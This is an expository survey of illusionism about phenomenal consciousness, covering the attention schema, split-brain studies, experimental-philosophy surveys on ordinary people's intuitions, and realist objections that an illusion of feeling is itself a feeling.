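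Graziano's attention schema theory is less good at explaining why red seems to differ in quality from green. The schema represents someone as taking hold of a colour, whichever colour it is, so the difference has to come from the brain's model of the object, such as an apple. A realist may also say that Graziano has described a zombie. He replies that the mechanism is so basic that brains probably evolved it, so he is not just designing a zombie. But if brains did evolve it, that would explain why people say they are conscious but leave open whether they are right.

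### Testing the attention schema

People can attend to a stimulus without being aware of it, and Graziano's theory predicts that their attention will then be less stable and easier to disrupt. According to Graziano, awareness of a stimulus is part of the brain's model of its attention to that stimulus, and engineers know that a control system works better when it contains a model of the thing it controls. Similarly, someone who loses feeling in an arm can still move it, but less steadily, and a knock disturbs it more, because the body schema no longer registers where the arm is.

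Webb, Kean and Graziano tested this in 2016. They flashed a visual stimulus and used masking so that people were aware of it in some conditions and not in others. The stimulus served as a cue in a task that measured where people were attending. It drew their attention whether or not they were aware of it, but when they were unaware of it, their attention was less stable over time and depended more on how strongly the stimulus contrasted with its background.

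Graziano's group also looked for the attention schema in the brain. In another experiment published in 2016, they scanned people's brains while a stimulus drew about the same amount of attention whether or not people were aware of it. Activity differed most between the two conditions in the temporoparietal junction, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet on each side of the brain. In a 2014 study, this region was among those that became active when people judged whether a cartoon face was aware of an object. Briefly disrupting the active spots with magnetic pulses made people worse at detecting visual stimuli themselves, while pulses to nearby spots had no significant effect. This suggests that the brain uses some of the same machinery to attribute awareness to other people and to itself.

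These results support the idea that reportable awareness helps to control attention, but they do not favour illusionism over realism. A realist who thinks that felt qualities affect behaviour would also expect people to control their attention better when they consciously see something. Researchers compared brain scans of people who said they saw a stimulus with scans of people who said they did not, so the extra activity could reflect a felt experience, a model of attention or just the act of reporting. In *Toward a standard model of consciousness*, Graziano, Guterstam and colleagues (2019) tried to reconcile the attention schema with several other theories, including the global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. If these theories are compatible, it is harder to treat the experiments as evidence for one over the rest.

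### Two hemispheres, two illusions?

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. Marinsek and Gazzaniga (2016), in *A Split-Brain Perspective on Illusionism*, argue that both halves remain conscious after the operation. If they are right and illusionism is true, each half must be able to introspect and sustain an illusion by itself. Usually only the left half can speak, so researchers have to question the right half in other ways.

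In 1977 LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga showed words to one half of the brain at a time in a patient known as P.S., who rated each word by pointing to a scale from 1 (good) to 7 (bad). The two halves' ratings differed by at least four points for 6 of the 12 words, and the right half's were almost always more negative. The left half rated "mother" and the patient's own name, Paul, as 1, while the right half gave them 6 or 7. In a second experiment, P.S. pointed to one of five options from "like very much" to "dislike very much", and the two halves agreed on 12 of 16 words. The researchers also put questions to the right half, which P.S. answered with Scrabble tiles. Asked what job he wanted, he spelled "automobile race", though he regularly said aloud that he wanted to be a draftsman.

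Another patient, L.B., rated pictures with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The ratings from his right hemisphere, including a thumbs-up for Churchill and a thumbs-down for Hitler, matched the spoken ratings from his left.

Marinsek and Gazzaniga think the right half might just have had bad associations with Hitler, but that the Scrabble answers are good evidence of introspection. They also take the disagreements as evidence that the halves have independent opinions. The first experiment is less convincing on this point than it looks, because the right half may have misunderstood the scale. In the second experiment, both halves very much liked "mom" and "Paul".

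Split-brain patients are also subject to illusions. Both halves of the brain see motion and outlines that are not there, and the left half explains what the right half did. When researchers showed a command to stand up only to a patient's right half, he stood and said he wanted to get a drink. After the right half of a patient called L.B. had given three thumbs-down in a row, the left half remarked, "Guess I'm antisocial". One early patient found herself putting on a dress with her right hand and pulling it off with her left, and she blamed poor coordination. None of these patients felt divided. Gazzaniga thinks that a system in the left half, which he calls the interpreter, keeps inventing explanations that make the person seem to be a single agent.

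For illusionists, this is the most useful part of the evidence, because it shows that people can sincerely and persistently misjudge their own minds. But a patient who is wrong about why he stood up is mistaken about the cause of his action. A realist can accept this and still think the patient cannot be wrong about whether he felt anything.

Marinsek and Gazzaniga admit that nobody has shown that the right half of the brain has phenomenal feelings in split-brain patients. They presume that it does because it can remember, categorise and direct attention, but this inference is safe only if feelings go with those abilities. Researchers also still disagree about whether the surgery divides consciousness at all, and *The Split-Brain phenomenon revisited* (2017) defends the view that the patient remains a single conscious agent with split perception.

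Marinsek and Gazzaniga conclude that illusionism is possible for these patients but cannot be tested properly until someone proposes a neural mechanism. They also suggest that there may be many "modular illusions", each arising from a different network, instead of a single illusion. Frankish welcomes this suggestion and thinks that each of us may contain several conscious or partly conscious subjects.

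### Why the mind might infer qualities

The theories of Dennett, Humphrey and Graziano all rely on some simplified or distorted picture of the brain's activity. Shabasson (2021), in *Illusionism about Phenomenal Consciousness*, argues that no such picture is needed. On his account, people come to believe in felt qualities by reasoning unconsciously from the little they can introspect.

Shabasson makes three assumptions about the mind. First, the brain sorts sensory states into types, such as the state that red things normally cause, and people can introspect the results but not the sorting. Second, people take these results to be infallible, because they cannot check them the way they can check a tomato's colour. Third, anyone who makes a judgement believes, at least tacitly, that something justifies it. He points out that it would be odd to say "it's raining, but I have no reason to believe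 that it is".

Suppose you look at a tomato and judge that you are having a red feel. The reasoning that Shabasson attributes to you goes roughly like this:

1. I cannot be wrong that I am having a red feel.
2. So something must justify this judgement.
3. So there is a property, phenomenal redness, that justifies it.

The physical make-up of your brain state is what really led you to judge that you were having a red feel, but you cannot introspect it, so your mind supplies phenomenal redness in its place. This property must also differ from the one that justifies judgements about green, because if a single property backed both, you would have no more reason to judge that you were having a red feel than a green one. You therefore take the two properties to differ in what they are like. Since each seems to have no parts, you conclude that you must have grasped each of them whole to tell them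 apart. You are not aware of drawing this conclusion, so it seems to you that you are directly acquainted with them.

Shabasson thinks this explains the other features too. People cannot describe what phenomenal redness is like because they do not represent it in any detail, but they are sure that they do, so they conclude that it is beyond words. It seems simple because they represent no parts, and private because they have nothing to compare with anyone else's. No explanation of it seems satisfactory because no property a scientist might propose would resemble it more than any other. Shabasson adds that dualists face this problem as much as physicalists do. If someone said that phenomenal redness is a certain non-physical property, we could just as easily imagine that property without the redness.

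The weakest step in Shabasson's argument is the inference from two different properties to two different feels. He defines what a thing is like as its essential properties, and in that sense the numbers seven and eight are also like something, though neither has a feel. His account may also predict too many feels. You know that you are thinking about Tuesday and not Wednesday, you can't introspect the process by which you know it, and you would find it strange to be told you were wrong. Yet you probably don't think that Tuesday-thoughts have a special quality. Shabasson might answer that being able to say what you are thinking about is justification enough.

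Illusionists also have to explain why the illusion is so strong. Kammerer has argued that Dennett's and Graziano's theories make it too weak. He compares them to an old stage trick in which a woman sits in front of a dark background with a black cloth over her head, and the audience, unable to see a head, concludes that she has none. The audience stops believing this as soon as someone explains the trick. If people believed in felt qualities only because their picture of the brain left things out, learning about the omission should end that belief too. Kammerer thinks the mind must positively misrepresent experience, just as two equal lines in an optical illusion still look unequal after someone has measured them.

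Shabasson accepts the demand and says his theory meets it, because the reasoning takes place in a part of the mind that new beliefs cannot influence. He offers this as a speculative hypothesis that would explain the strength of the illusion. Dennett or Graziano could say the same about the inferences their theories require, though Kammerer doubts that this is the natural way to read Dennett.

### Representing what nothing has

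Shabasson claims that people do not represent felt qualities in any detail. He accepts the awkward consequence that when you concentrate on the red of a tomato, you are contemplating nothing at all, though you are sure you are contemplating something. Many illusionists would prefer to say that you are representing a quality that does not exist, but they then have to explain how a brain could represent it.

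The usual explanations of how thoughts get their content do not help much in explaining how people can think about phenomenal properties if nothing has them. On one popular view, a thought is about water because water causes thoughts of that kind, but a property that nothing has cannot cause thoughts. Thoughts about unicorns are easier to explain, because someone can combine the idea of a horse with the idea of a horn. Phenomenal redness does not seem to have parts to combine.

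Joseph Levine doubted in 2001 that illusionists could explain why people's ideas of their experiences are so rich and definite. He suggested that when we think about what an experience is like, the thought contains the felt quality itself. Katalin Balog, who also thinks such thoughts contain the experience, turned Levine's doubt into a dilemma. She argues that if illusionism is true, our concepts of felt qualities are either meaningful but always misapplied, in which case it is a miracle that we have them, or meaningless "mental junk". She thinks we understand talk of representing felt qualities only because we are already acquainted with the qualities themselves.

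Frankish questions whether putting a quality inside a thought would explain anything, since a thought containing iron filings would not thereby be about iron. Rey adds that some mechanism would have to detect the quality's features and pass them to the rest of the mind, and illusionists could then appeal to that mechanism directly. This is a fair point against the idea that containing a quality is enough, but Levine's worry does not depend on that idea. Illusionists still have to explain what makes a representation one of felt redness and not just of some brain state.

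One of Frankish's two suggestions is that a concept's content depends on its role in the mind. The concept of phenomenal red would get its content from its links to other concepts, to sensory states, and to the associations and behaviour that go with seeing red. This role could be the same whether or not any phenomenal quality exists. It could also be complicated even if the concept seems simple. Frankish mentions people with pain asymbolia, who recognise their pains but no longer find them distressing. If their concept of pain contains less than ours, then ours must have at least two components.

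The second suggestion is that the concept combines a general idea with an ability to recognise something. People might have a theory, whether inborn, learned or worked out for themselves, that experience has simple, intrinsic properties that they know directly. They can also recognise the state they are in when they see red. Together these give them the idea of *this kind* of phenomenal property. In the same way, a gullible guest at a séance might point at some cheesecloth and talk about "that kind of ectoplasm". The guest has picked out something real but described it as something that does not exist.

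This suggestion gives illusionists an answer to Balog, since a concept with a theory built into it can be meaningful yet always misapplied, without any miracle. Whether the answer works depends on where the theory comes from. The description "simple, intrinsic and immediately known" does not include a *feel*, and a realist will say that people understand it as they do only because they have felt something. If Frankish adds feels to the description, he must explain how people got the idea of a feel, which was the original problem.

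Jesse Prinz raised the related objection that people can distinguish far more shades than they have concepts for, so an illusion made up only of beliefs would be too coarse. Frankish replies that introspection might get its detail from the senses. The visual system represents the exact shade of the tomato, and introspection could represent a phenomenal property as the one that goes with *that* shade. This would explain why experience seems finely varied without requiring a separate concept for every shade. Frankish concedes that his account is still hand-waving, but he thinks realists are no better off, since they have not explained how being acquainted with a quality would give anyone a rich idea of it.

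## Whether ordinary people share the intuition

Dennett, Humphrey, Graziano and Shabasson all assume in their theories that people generally think their experiences have felt qualities. Philosophers rarely checked this assumption until about 2008, when some began asking ordinary people about minds.

### Mandik's quietism

Mandik (2016), in *Meta-Illusionism and Qualia Quietism*, agrees with illusionists in not believing in phenomenal properties, but doubts that anyone is under an illusion of having them. For him, an illusion is more than a widespread false belief. Many people think that 1 is a prime number, for example, but that isn't an illusion. An illusion requires something one can easily show or tell people that reliably produces the false impression, such as a drawing of two equal lines that look unequal.

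His example of an illusion in reasoning is the Monty Hall problem. A game-show contestant picks one of three closed doors, knowing that one hides a car and the other two hide goats. The host opens another door to reveal a goat and lets the contestant switch to the remaining one. Most people think switching makes no difference, but it raises the chance of winning the car from one in three to two in three.

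Mandik thinks introspection has no comparable effect. In his view, someone who looks at a patch of green and attends to the experience does not find it out of the ordinary or contrary to the laws of nature, although Frankish had described phenomenal properties as anomalous and even magical. The experience may come to seem that way to people who wonder how it could be a brain process, but Mandik thinks they need a good deal of philosophy to find that question compelling.

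Mandik also complains that "phenomenal" has no clear content. Philosophers explain it as "qualitative", "feely" or "what-it's-like", which are technical terms defined by one another. A radical realist can escape the circle by looking inward and saying "properties like that". Illusionists can't do this because they think there is nothing there to point at, so they have to say what their supposed illusion is an illusion *of*. Mandik's own position is qualia quietism, the view that such terms mean too little for affirming or denying qualia to be informative.

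Frankish is sympathetic, but thinks Mandik overstates his case. He concedes that introspection alone does not make people judge that their experiences are anomalous. They first have to learn the phenomenality language game, with its after-images and zombies, just as the Monty Hall problem fools only people who already have some grasp of probability. But he says that many people outside philosophy know some of the game's moves, and that children invent a few for themselves. Once people have learned the game and reflected a little, he says, they reliably conclude that felt qualities are real and hard to explain. He compares quietism to a comedy sketch in which a psychiatrist's only advice is "Stop it!"

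The comparison with Monty Hall has a weakness. People can learn what probability is without being taught the wrong answer to the puzzle. But the language game, as Frankish describes it, includes the claims that felt qualities are private, ineffable and intrinsic, so learning it may amount to learning the mistake.

### A robot that sees red

Sytsma and Machery (*Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, 2009) reasoned that if experience makes felt qualities obvious to everyone, ordinary people should classify mental states as philosophers do. Philosophers group seeing red with feeling pain because they think both feel like something. Sytsma and Machery told people about either a normal undergraduate, Timmy, or a simple robot, Jimmy, which had a video camera, wheels and two grasping arms. The character either picked out a coloured box or received an electric shock. People then rated whether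 the character saw red or felt pain, on a seven-point scale with a midpoint of 4.

The sample included 372 people who had majored in philosophy or had some graduate training in it, and 231 who had not. These were the average ratings:

| | Philosophers | Non-philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| The student saw red | 5.90 | 5.98 |
| The student felt pain | 6.44 | 6.15 |
| The robot saw red | 3.48 | 5.15 |
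| The robot felt pain | 2.02 | 2.54 |

In a study by Sytsma and Machery, philosophers tended to deny that a robot saw red or felt pain. Other people denied that it felt pain but agreed that it saw red. Sytsma and Machery concluded that ordinary people do not have the philosophers' concept of phenomenal consciousness.

They first suggested that ordinary people sort mental states by whether they are pleasant or unpleasant. In a later experiment, non-philosophers agreed that the robot could smell isoamyl acetate, a chemical few of them would have known (5.31), but were undecided about banana (4.11) and vomit (4.15). Sytsma now doubts this explanation and suggests that people think of colours and pains as qualities that exist independently of the mind. If he is right, people who misdescribe redness are mistaken about tomatoes, as the outward-looking version of illusionism holds, and not about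 their own minds.

The main objection is that "saw red" is ambiguous. People who say that the robot saw red may mean only that it detected the colour. Fiala, Arico and Nichols gave people a list of statements to choose from, including that the character "detected green" and "saw green". Only 28 per cent then said that the robot saw green, compared with 57 per cent who said that the human did.

Sytsma, in *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind*, found these results odd, since only half of the participants agreed that a normal human who had picked out a green box had detected green. He repeated the experiment with 90 people and a blue box, and 42 per cent said that the robot saw blue, compared with 67.5 per cent for the human. When he changed the wording to "saw the blue box" and asked 100 more people, slightly over half said that the robot did. This weakens the objection,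 but the other words available to people clearly affect how willing they are to say that a robot sees.

Chalmers had predicted in 1996 that words like "pain" would suggest a felt state more readily than words like "see". He also thinks most people have ideas of particular felt states, such as pain or the look of a colour, but takes no position on whether they have a single category that covers them all. The most common puzzles about felt states require only the particular ideas. For example, someone can wonder whether your green looks like her red without grouping colours with pains. So even if Sytsma and Machery are right that ordinary people lack the philosophers' category, those people may still believe in felt qualities and find them puzzling.

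Peressini (2014), in *Blurring Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, also found limits to what experiments with robots can show. He concluded that ordinary people have a notion of qualia, but a physical one that differs from the philosophers'. That conclusion would suit a conservative realist better than an illusionist.

Questionnaires are also hard to word because most people don't use the key terms as philosophers do. In *'Experience', Ordinary and Philosophical*, Sytsma and Fischer searched large collections of text and found that people outside universities mostly use "experience" for knowledge, sources of knowledge or public events. In the data for Fischer and Sytsma's *Zombie Intuitions*, the philosophers' sense of "zombie" accounts for under 1 per cent of what people have in mind. People might have the concept without a word for it, but researchers cannot assume that participants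 understand the question as philosophers would.

### What people think science can explain

Chalmers noted in 2018 that hardly anyone had tested the two central intuitions, that consciousness is hard to explain and that it is not physical. Gottlieb and Lombrozo (2018), in *Can Science Explain the Human Mind?*, came closest. They recruited 317 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. People rated how strongly they agreed that science could one day fully explain each of 46 mental phenomena, including falling in love, reaching for objects and using language. Separate groups rated the phenomena on other features, such as complexity.

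The more people thought a phenomenon involved a feeling that only the person having it could know, the less they thought science could explain it (a correlation of −0.67 across the 46 items). Complexity was almost uncorrelated with this judgment (−0.06).

Gottlieb and Lombrozo then tested the parts of that description separately with 218 new participants, and the results suggest that this may not simply be the hard problem. The best predictor of doubt was whether only the person having the experience can know that she is having it. Whether there is something it is like to have the experience added nothing once they controlled for the other features. People were also more doubtful about things that make humans exceptional and things under conscious control. Neither has much to do with felt qualities, and a theory of the illusion of redness would not explain people's doubts about them.

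The study also shows only which phenomena people find harder to explain than others. Sytsma and Ozdemir (2019) pointed out in *No Problem* that average agreement was above the neutral point for the vast majority of items. Most participants thought that science would eventually explain these phenomena.

In *Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?* (2021), Díaz asked about the intuition more directly. Participants read that pain always comes with activity in a brain region called the dorsal posterior insula, and that the location of the activity determines whether the pain throbs or stabs. They then rated the statements that this activity fully explains the properties of pain and that the feeling of pain is just this activity. Díaz first ran the survey alongside matching questions about water and H₂O, and then varied how much he told participants.

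| Participants | What they read about pain and the brain | Agreed that brain activity fully explains pain | Agreed that pain is just brain activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | The full account | 81% | 79% |
| 64 | The full account, part of it or nothing | 81% | 77% |
| 60 | An account stressing that the relation is controversial | 47% | 57% |

In the first survey, people accepted the claims about pain roughly as readily as those about water. In the third, some of those who disagreed said that pain is more than neural activity, but just as many complained that brain science is still elementary. Only about a quarter of the 60 gave the first kind of reason, and the people who sorted the answers often disagreed about how to classify them.

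In a fourth survey, of 119 people, Díaz added statements affirming the problem, for example that brain activity cannot explain what it is like to feel pain. On the combined answers, 41 per cent leaned towards there being a problem and 48 per cent leaned against. People who thought the science was good or complete were less likely to see a problem. Neither scores on trick questions that reward reflection nor answers to a questionnaire about attending to one's feelings made a significant difference. Díaz concluded that people who report a problem do so because they doubt the science, and that there is probably no hard problem of consciousness.

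That is too strong, partly because 41 per cent is a large minority. The doubts about the science may also be an effect of the intuition, since someone who already thinks that pain cannot be brain activity has a reason to think poorly of research supporting the view that it is. Díaz tested for this with the questionnaire about feelings, but its questions, such as whether examining one's feelings helps with personal problems, are a poor measure of how well someone knows what pain is like. On average, the 119 people also slightly agreed both that brain activity fully explains the properties of pain (4.24 out of 7) and that it cannot explain what pain is like (4.33).

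Díaz's results also count against only one of the two mistakes that illusionists attribute to people. They are evidence against a widespread sense that felt qualities are *anomalous*, which was Mandik's point, but they leave open whether people believe in felt qualities. Someone who agrees that the feeling of pain is just brain activity can still believe that the feeling is real. The survey text even described pains that people feel as throbbing, and participants could believe in these feelings without accepting anything non-physical. Mandik would ask what a belief in felt qualities amounts to if it doesn't include the belief that they are anomalous.

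### Whether the intuition has to be universal

Chalmers accepts that the intuitions are not universal, at least among people who have thought about the matter, because some philosophers reject all of them. He thinks many of these people still feel inclined towards the intuitions but have stronger reasons to resist them, just as a physicalist may feel inclined towards dualism. He expects more people to think that Mary learns something than that zombies are conceivable, and more to find consciousness hard to explain than to think it non-physical.

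Chalmers tentatively assumes that what people say about consciousness depends partly on mechanisms that nearly all humans share and partly on language, culture and theory, which can sometimes outweigh the shared part. A good solution to the meta-problem would then explain both why many people have the intuitions and why some do not. Even if nothing were shared, he thinks the intuitions of those who have them would be worth explaining, especially for illusionists. In *Is the hard problem of consciousness universal?*, Chalmers (2020) claims that a good majority of people tend to report the intuitions, at least among reflective people in contemporary Western cultures. Díaz's trick questions did not support the part about reflection, though someone can be good at trick questions without having thought about their own experience.

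The restriction to Western cultures leaves open whether people elsewhere share the intuition. Sytsma and Ozdemir extended the robot experiment across cultures and concluded that the concept of phenomenal consciousness is not widespread. Such a comparison can show whether the original pattern was peculiar to one population, but it does not establish what people mean when they say that a robot sees. Nelder et al. (2026) studied how children, adolescents and adults in 33 communities think about animals' thoughts and feelings. Their sample is much broader, but the study concerns who has feelings, and someone can be sure that dogs feel pain without finding pain mysterious. Irvine, commenting on Chalmers, recommends linguistic and ethnographic methods as well as questionnaires.

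### If people learn it

Frankish thinks the illusion may be hardwired into introspection and the way people perceive one another, but he allows that culture may also shape how people conceive of consciousness. If people get the intuition mainly from their culture, theories in which the brain produces it unaided lose support.

Shabasson's theory is the most vulnerable to evidence that ordinary people lack the intuition. If people unconsciously reason their way to felt qualities, as he holds, the belief should turn up in people who have never heard of qualia. Kammerer's proposal that introspection relies on an innate theory of experience is vulnerable for the same reason. Graziano's theory is less so. An attention schema would lead people to say that they are aware of things, and nearly everybody says that. The evidence would count against his theory only if people with no philosophical background,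 when pressed, did not describe awareness as a non-physical essence the way his robot does.

Those who think the illusion is hardwired can reply, as Chalmers does, that the surveys record what people conclude, not how things seem to them. Someone who has measured the two lines will tick "equal" on a questionnaire even though one still looks longer. Díaz's participants may likewise have reported a conclusion rather than an impression when they deferred to the neuroscientists. This reply is reasonable, but those who make it still need other evidence that people have the impression.

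An illusionist could instead hold that introspection gives everyone a simplified picture of what the brain is doing, that only this picture is inborn, and that some people learn to describe it as an inner world of private qualities. Frankish already separates the picture from the judgement people make about it, so he could accept this without changing much. But he would then have less reason to compare the judgement to a visual illusion, and Mandik's advice to stop talking about qualia would be more useful than Frankish allows.

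Ozdemir (2022), in *Empirical Evidence Against Phenomenal Theses*, argues that philosophers usually defend phenomenal consciousness by appealing to intuitions they take to be natural and widespread. Ozdemir asks why anyone should believe in phenomenal consciousness if few people have these intuitions, and calls this the "reverse meta-problem". A realist can reply that a toothache may have a feel whether or not the person with it has a theory about it, but a realist who says this gives up the claim that the intuitions are widespread.

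Nobody yet knows how much of the intuition comes from training. The philosophers Sytsma and Machery surveyed may have learned to group seeing red with feeling pain, or people who already grouped them may have been more likely to take up philosophy. Asking students the same questions before and after their first course in the philosophy of mind would help separate these explanations.

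## The objection that an illusion is itself an experience

Surveys can show how many people have the impression that their experiences have a feel, but many realists think one such person is enough to refute illusionism. In an illusion, something seems to be the case but isn't. These realists argue that this can't happen with feelings, because anyone who seems to have a feeling has one.

### The appearance and the reality

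A stick half under water looks bent but is straight. The American philosopher John Searle denied that conscious experience can differ from how it seems in this way. In a 1997 passage quoted by Frankish, he wrote that for consciousness "the existence of the appearance is the reality". On this view, anyone who seems to herself to be having a conscious experience really is having one. Kripke made the same point when he remarked that anything that feels like pain is pain.

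Suppose Ann's molar hurts and she thinks it is damaged, but her dentist finds nothing wrong with it. Ann learns that she was wrong about the tooth, but it is hard to see how she could learn that she had not been in pain. In *The Illusion of Illusionism*, the philosopher Raymond Tallis invites readers to try doubting a toothache while they have one. He says that someone who sees a pink elephant may be wrong about the elephant, but not about having the experience of seeing one.

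Tallis also argues, more generally, that nothing can misrepresent unless it first presents something to someone conscious. In his view, a cloud's reflection in a puddle becomes a representation only when a conscious subject looks at it. If he is right, an illusionist who explains Ann's pain as an illusion has explained one experience by another.

The objection can also take the form of a regress. Even if Ann only seems to be in agony, seeming to be in agony is already dreadful, so the seeming has a feel. If the illusionist replies that this feel is an illusion too, then there is a further seeming, which is just as dreadful. Wherever the illusionist stops, a feel remains.

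Jesse Prinz turns the objection into a dilemma about what the seemings are. If they are phenomenal states, the illusionist has not eliminated phenomenal experience. If they are beliefs, they are too coarse to match the many shades people can tell apart.

### Two senses of "seem"

"It seems to Ann that she is in pain" can mean that she has an experience that feels the way pain feels. It can also mean that she is in a state that represents her as being in pain and so inclines her to judge that she is. The second sense is common in everyday speech. For example, it may seem to Ann that the chemist's will be shut by now, though its being shut has no special feel.

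The objection succeeds if "seems" is used in the phenomenal sense. An experience with the same feel as pain has a felt quality, and Frankish agrees that there is then trivially no gap between seeming and reality. An illusionist who used "seems" this way would contradict their own view.

Frankish uses it in the representational sense. He means that introspection represents Ann as having a throb, which he thinks it can do even when there is no throb. Realists may reply that representing oneself as having a feeling is very different from having one. Frankish answers that this is just what the two sides disagree about. A realist who simply insists that nobody could represent a feel without having it assumes that illusionism is false without giving a reason to think so.

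Beghetto (2023), in *The Realist Dilemma*, uses this distinction to examine what she calls the No-Gap thesis, that the appearance and reality of a phenomenal property are indistinguishable. If "appearance" is meant in the phenomenal sense, illusionists can accept the thesis as true but empty. They can agree that a felt quality would be just as it appeared, much as someone who doesn't believe in unicorns can agree that a unicorn would have a horn. If "appearance" means a disposition to judge, the thesis implies that anyone disposed to judge that she has a felt quality does have one, which illusionists deny.

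Tallis's claim about representation, if true, would rule out the second sense. But Dennett's drone, which steers clear of red crosses, could swerve away from a barn with one painted on its roof. It would then misrepresent the barn, and few people would say that it had an experience. Tallis could answer that the drone represents things only for its engineers, as the puddle does for an onlooker. He would then have to say something similar about the unconscious stages of human vision, which psychologists describe as representing edges and distances. Many realists about felt qualities would not accept that.

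Frankish considers another version of the objection, which some remarks by Martine Nida-Rümelin suggested to him. Someone who says that there is a green patch on the wall can retreat, if challenged, to saying that there seems to be one. She cannot retreat further and say that there seems to seem to be one, so her second statement is as cautious as possible. Frankish agrees that we treat sincere reports of this kind as authoritative and have no everyday way of correcting them. But her caution about the wall does not make her an expert on her own mind. When she says that there seems to be a green patch, she leaves open what the seeming consists in, unless she adds that her experience has a greenish feel.

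The paper *Establishing Illusionism* raises the "pre-illusion problem". Illusionists reject felt qualities because such qualities would be anomalous. But people can know what a felt quality is like only by having one, so illusionists must have had felt qualities to find them anomalous. If they reply that felt qualities can be known in some other way, then the qualities are less anomalous than they thought, and they have less reason to deny them.

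A person can tell from a drawing of a Penrose triangle that no such object could exist. Illusionists think that introspection provides something like the drawing. It represents a simple, private quality, and people can tell from the representation that nothing physical would fit it. The realist can object that an introspective "drawing" of a feel would have to be made of feels. That brings the argument back to the two senses of "seem", so the pre-illusion problem adds little to Searle's objection.

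### Whether the illusion has a feel of its own

Frankish thinks there is an alternative to Prinz's two options. The seemings could be states that are as detailed as sensory states but have no feel. A paint-matching machine, for example, distinguishes thousands of shades without having feelings or beliefs. Introspection might get this kind of detail from vision, and Frankish expects beliefs to contribute to the seemings as well. This answers the complaint about coarseness, but he still has to explain how such states could represent feels at all.

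He rejects the first step of the regress. The state that represents Ann as being in agony gets its content from its causes and effects, so it does not have to be awful to represent awfulness, just as the word "loud" does not have to be loud.

Pereboom thinks this is inadequate, because having the illusion does seem to feel like something. He treats this appearance as another mistake of the same kind. If introspection can wrongly represent Ann's brain state as having an awful feel, it can also wrongly represent her representation of that state as having one. Frankish calls the proposal coherent.

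Pereboom's proposal does not commit him to an infinite series of misrepresentations. Ann's tooth hurts, and introspection misrepresents the state of her brain as awful. If she then thinks about how the pain seems to her, introspection misrepresents that seeming as awful too. A third misrepresentation would occur only if she thought about the seeming of the seeming. Pereboom sees no reason to suppose that people represent these further states, or that, if they did, they would represent them as having a feel. Frankish adds that mental states seem to have felt qualities only when someone introspects them, and that the human capacity for introspection is limited.

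An endless series of illusions would be fatal to illusionism if each illusion needed the next one to deceive anyone. On the illusionist's account it does not, because a representation misleads Ann through its effects on what she thinks, dreads and does. The realist may protest that the seeming was awful before Ann thought about it. Illusionists can answer, much as Blackmore does with the fridge light, that Ann can check whether the seeming was awful only by thinking about it. This answer removes one piece of the realist's evidence, but it does not show that the seeming wasn't already awful.

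Frankish still finds Pereboom's proposal puzzling. He asks why introspection should represent a representation as having the same quality as the thing it represents. He suspects there may be no second misrepresentation, and that people merely assume an illusion of pain would have to contain the pain. Kammerer's work gives him some support by explaining why people might assume this.

### Who is fooled

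The illusion of felt qualities seems to need an audience. If that audience is a conscious spectator inside the head, illusionists have brought back the Cartesian Theatre. Tallis makes a similar complaint about Dennett's comparison with a computer desktop, because the icons simplify the machine's workings for a conscious user.

Frankish accepts that something in the brain has to produce the introspective representations, but he denies that anything else in the brain has to watch them. When vision represents a tomato, no inner observer has to look at the representation, and he sees no reason why introspection should be different. Many systems respond to the illusion, none of them intelligent by itself. One might prompt Ann to groan, while another makes her dread the evening and a third supplies the words "it's unbearable". Only Ann as a whole, or at least her whole central nervous system, is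 under the illusion.

An illusionist can still believe in something like an inner show. Humphrey's feedback loops are new activity that the brain creates, rather than a replay of information it already has, and they can affect what the animal does only if the brain monitors them. But the monitoring system only has to produce representations. Frankish also thinks there could be many small shows at once, which he compares to fringe events around a town with no official performance in a central hall.

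The realist will say that a collection of unconscious systems cannot add up to someone who is fooled. If being fooled means judging wrongly and acting on the judgement, they can, just as they can add up to someone who is wrong about the date of Easter. If the realist instead means that being fooled requires a misleading feeling, the claim is true, but it relies again on the phenomenal sense of "seem".

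### Why this illusion seems impossible

Illusionists can therefore claim that their view is consistent, but many people who follow the reasoning will still feel that it must contain a trick. Kammerer thinks illusionists have to explain this reaction, a task he calls the illusion meta-problem in *The illusion of conscious experience*. Chalmers calls it the resistance problem.

The puzzle goes beyond the strength of the illusion. People can accept that two lines of equal length only look unequal, and perhaps they resist a similar conclusion about experience merely because they believe in their own feelings more firmly. Kammerer tests this suggestion with his belief that he has two hands. It would take a great deal of evidence to persuade him otherwise, yet he can easily imagine that he has none and is hallucinating them. When he tries to imagine seeming to have an experience of red without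 having one, he cannot form any clear idea of what he is supposed to imagine.

Kammerer distinguishes this from being wrong about a feeling one really has. Pereboom and Christopher Hill discuss a case in which a blindfolded student at a fraternity initiation expects someone to cut his throat with a razor. When an icicle touches his skin, he judges that he is in pain. Pereboom uses the case to argue that people may be fallible about their own feelings. Kammerer agrees that it is easy to understand as a mistaken judgement about a sensation of cold. But illusionists need something like the supposition that everything appeared to the student just as if he were in pain, though he was never in pain, and that is much harder to suppose.

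Kammerer's explanation is that introspection relies on a theory of mind that people are born with. They use it automatically to interpret one another and themselves, and they can neither inspect its principles nor change them by argument. He first presented the explanation in 2016. As Frankish summarises it, the inborn theory holds that people learn about the world through experiences, and that a false experience of a thing affects a person's mind exactly as a true one would, except that the thing is missing. This works well for roses. It breaks down when the thing is an experience:

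1. Suppose that Julie has a false experience of an experience, say of seeing a red rose.
2. Then her mind is affected exactly as it would be if she had a true experience of seeing a red rose, but she is not having the experience of seeing one.
3. If she had a true experience of seeing a red rose, in this sense, she would be having the experience of seeing one, since otherwise it would not be true.
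4. So a mind affected in that way is having the experience of seeing a red rose.
5. So Julie is having that experience and is not having it.

The rose is outside Julie, so it can be absent while her mind stays the same, but her experience is part of how her mind is affected and cannot be absent unless her mind is different.

Kammerer later worried that the definition of a false experience could look arbitrary, and in 2019 he derived the same result from a more general principle. He proposed that, according to the inborn theory, an experience makes something appear to a person by resembling it. The experience of a red rose resembles the presence of a red rose more than any other state Julie's mind could be in, so it makes a red rose appear to her. For it to appear to Julie that she is having this experience, her mind must be in the state that most resembles the experience. Nothing resembles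 a thing as closely as the thing itself, so that state must be the experience of a red rose, and the appearance cannot be false.

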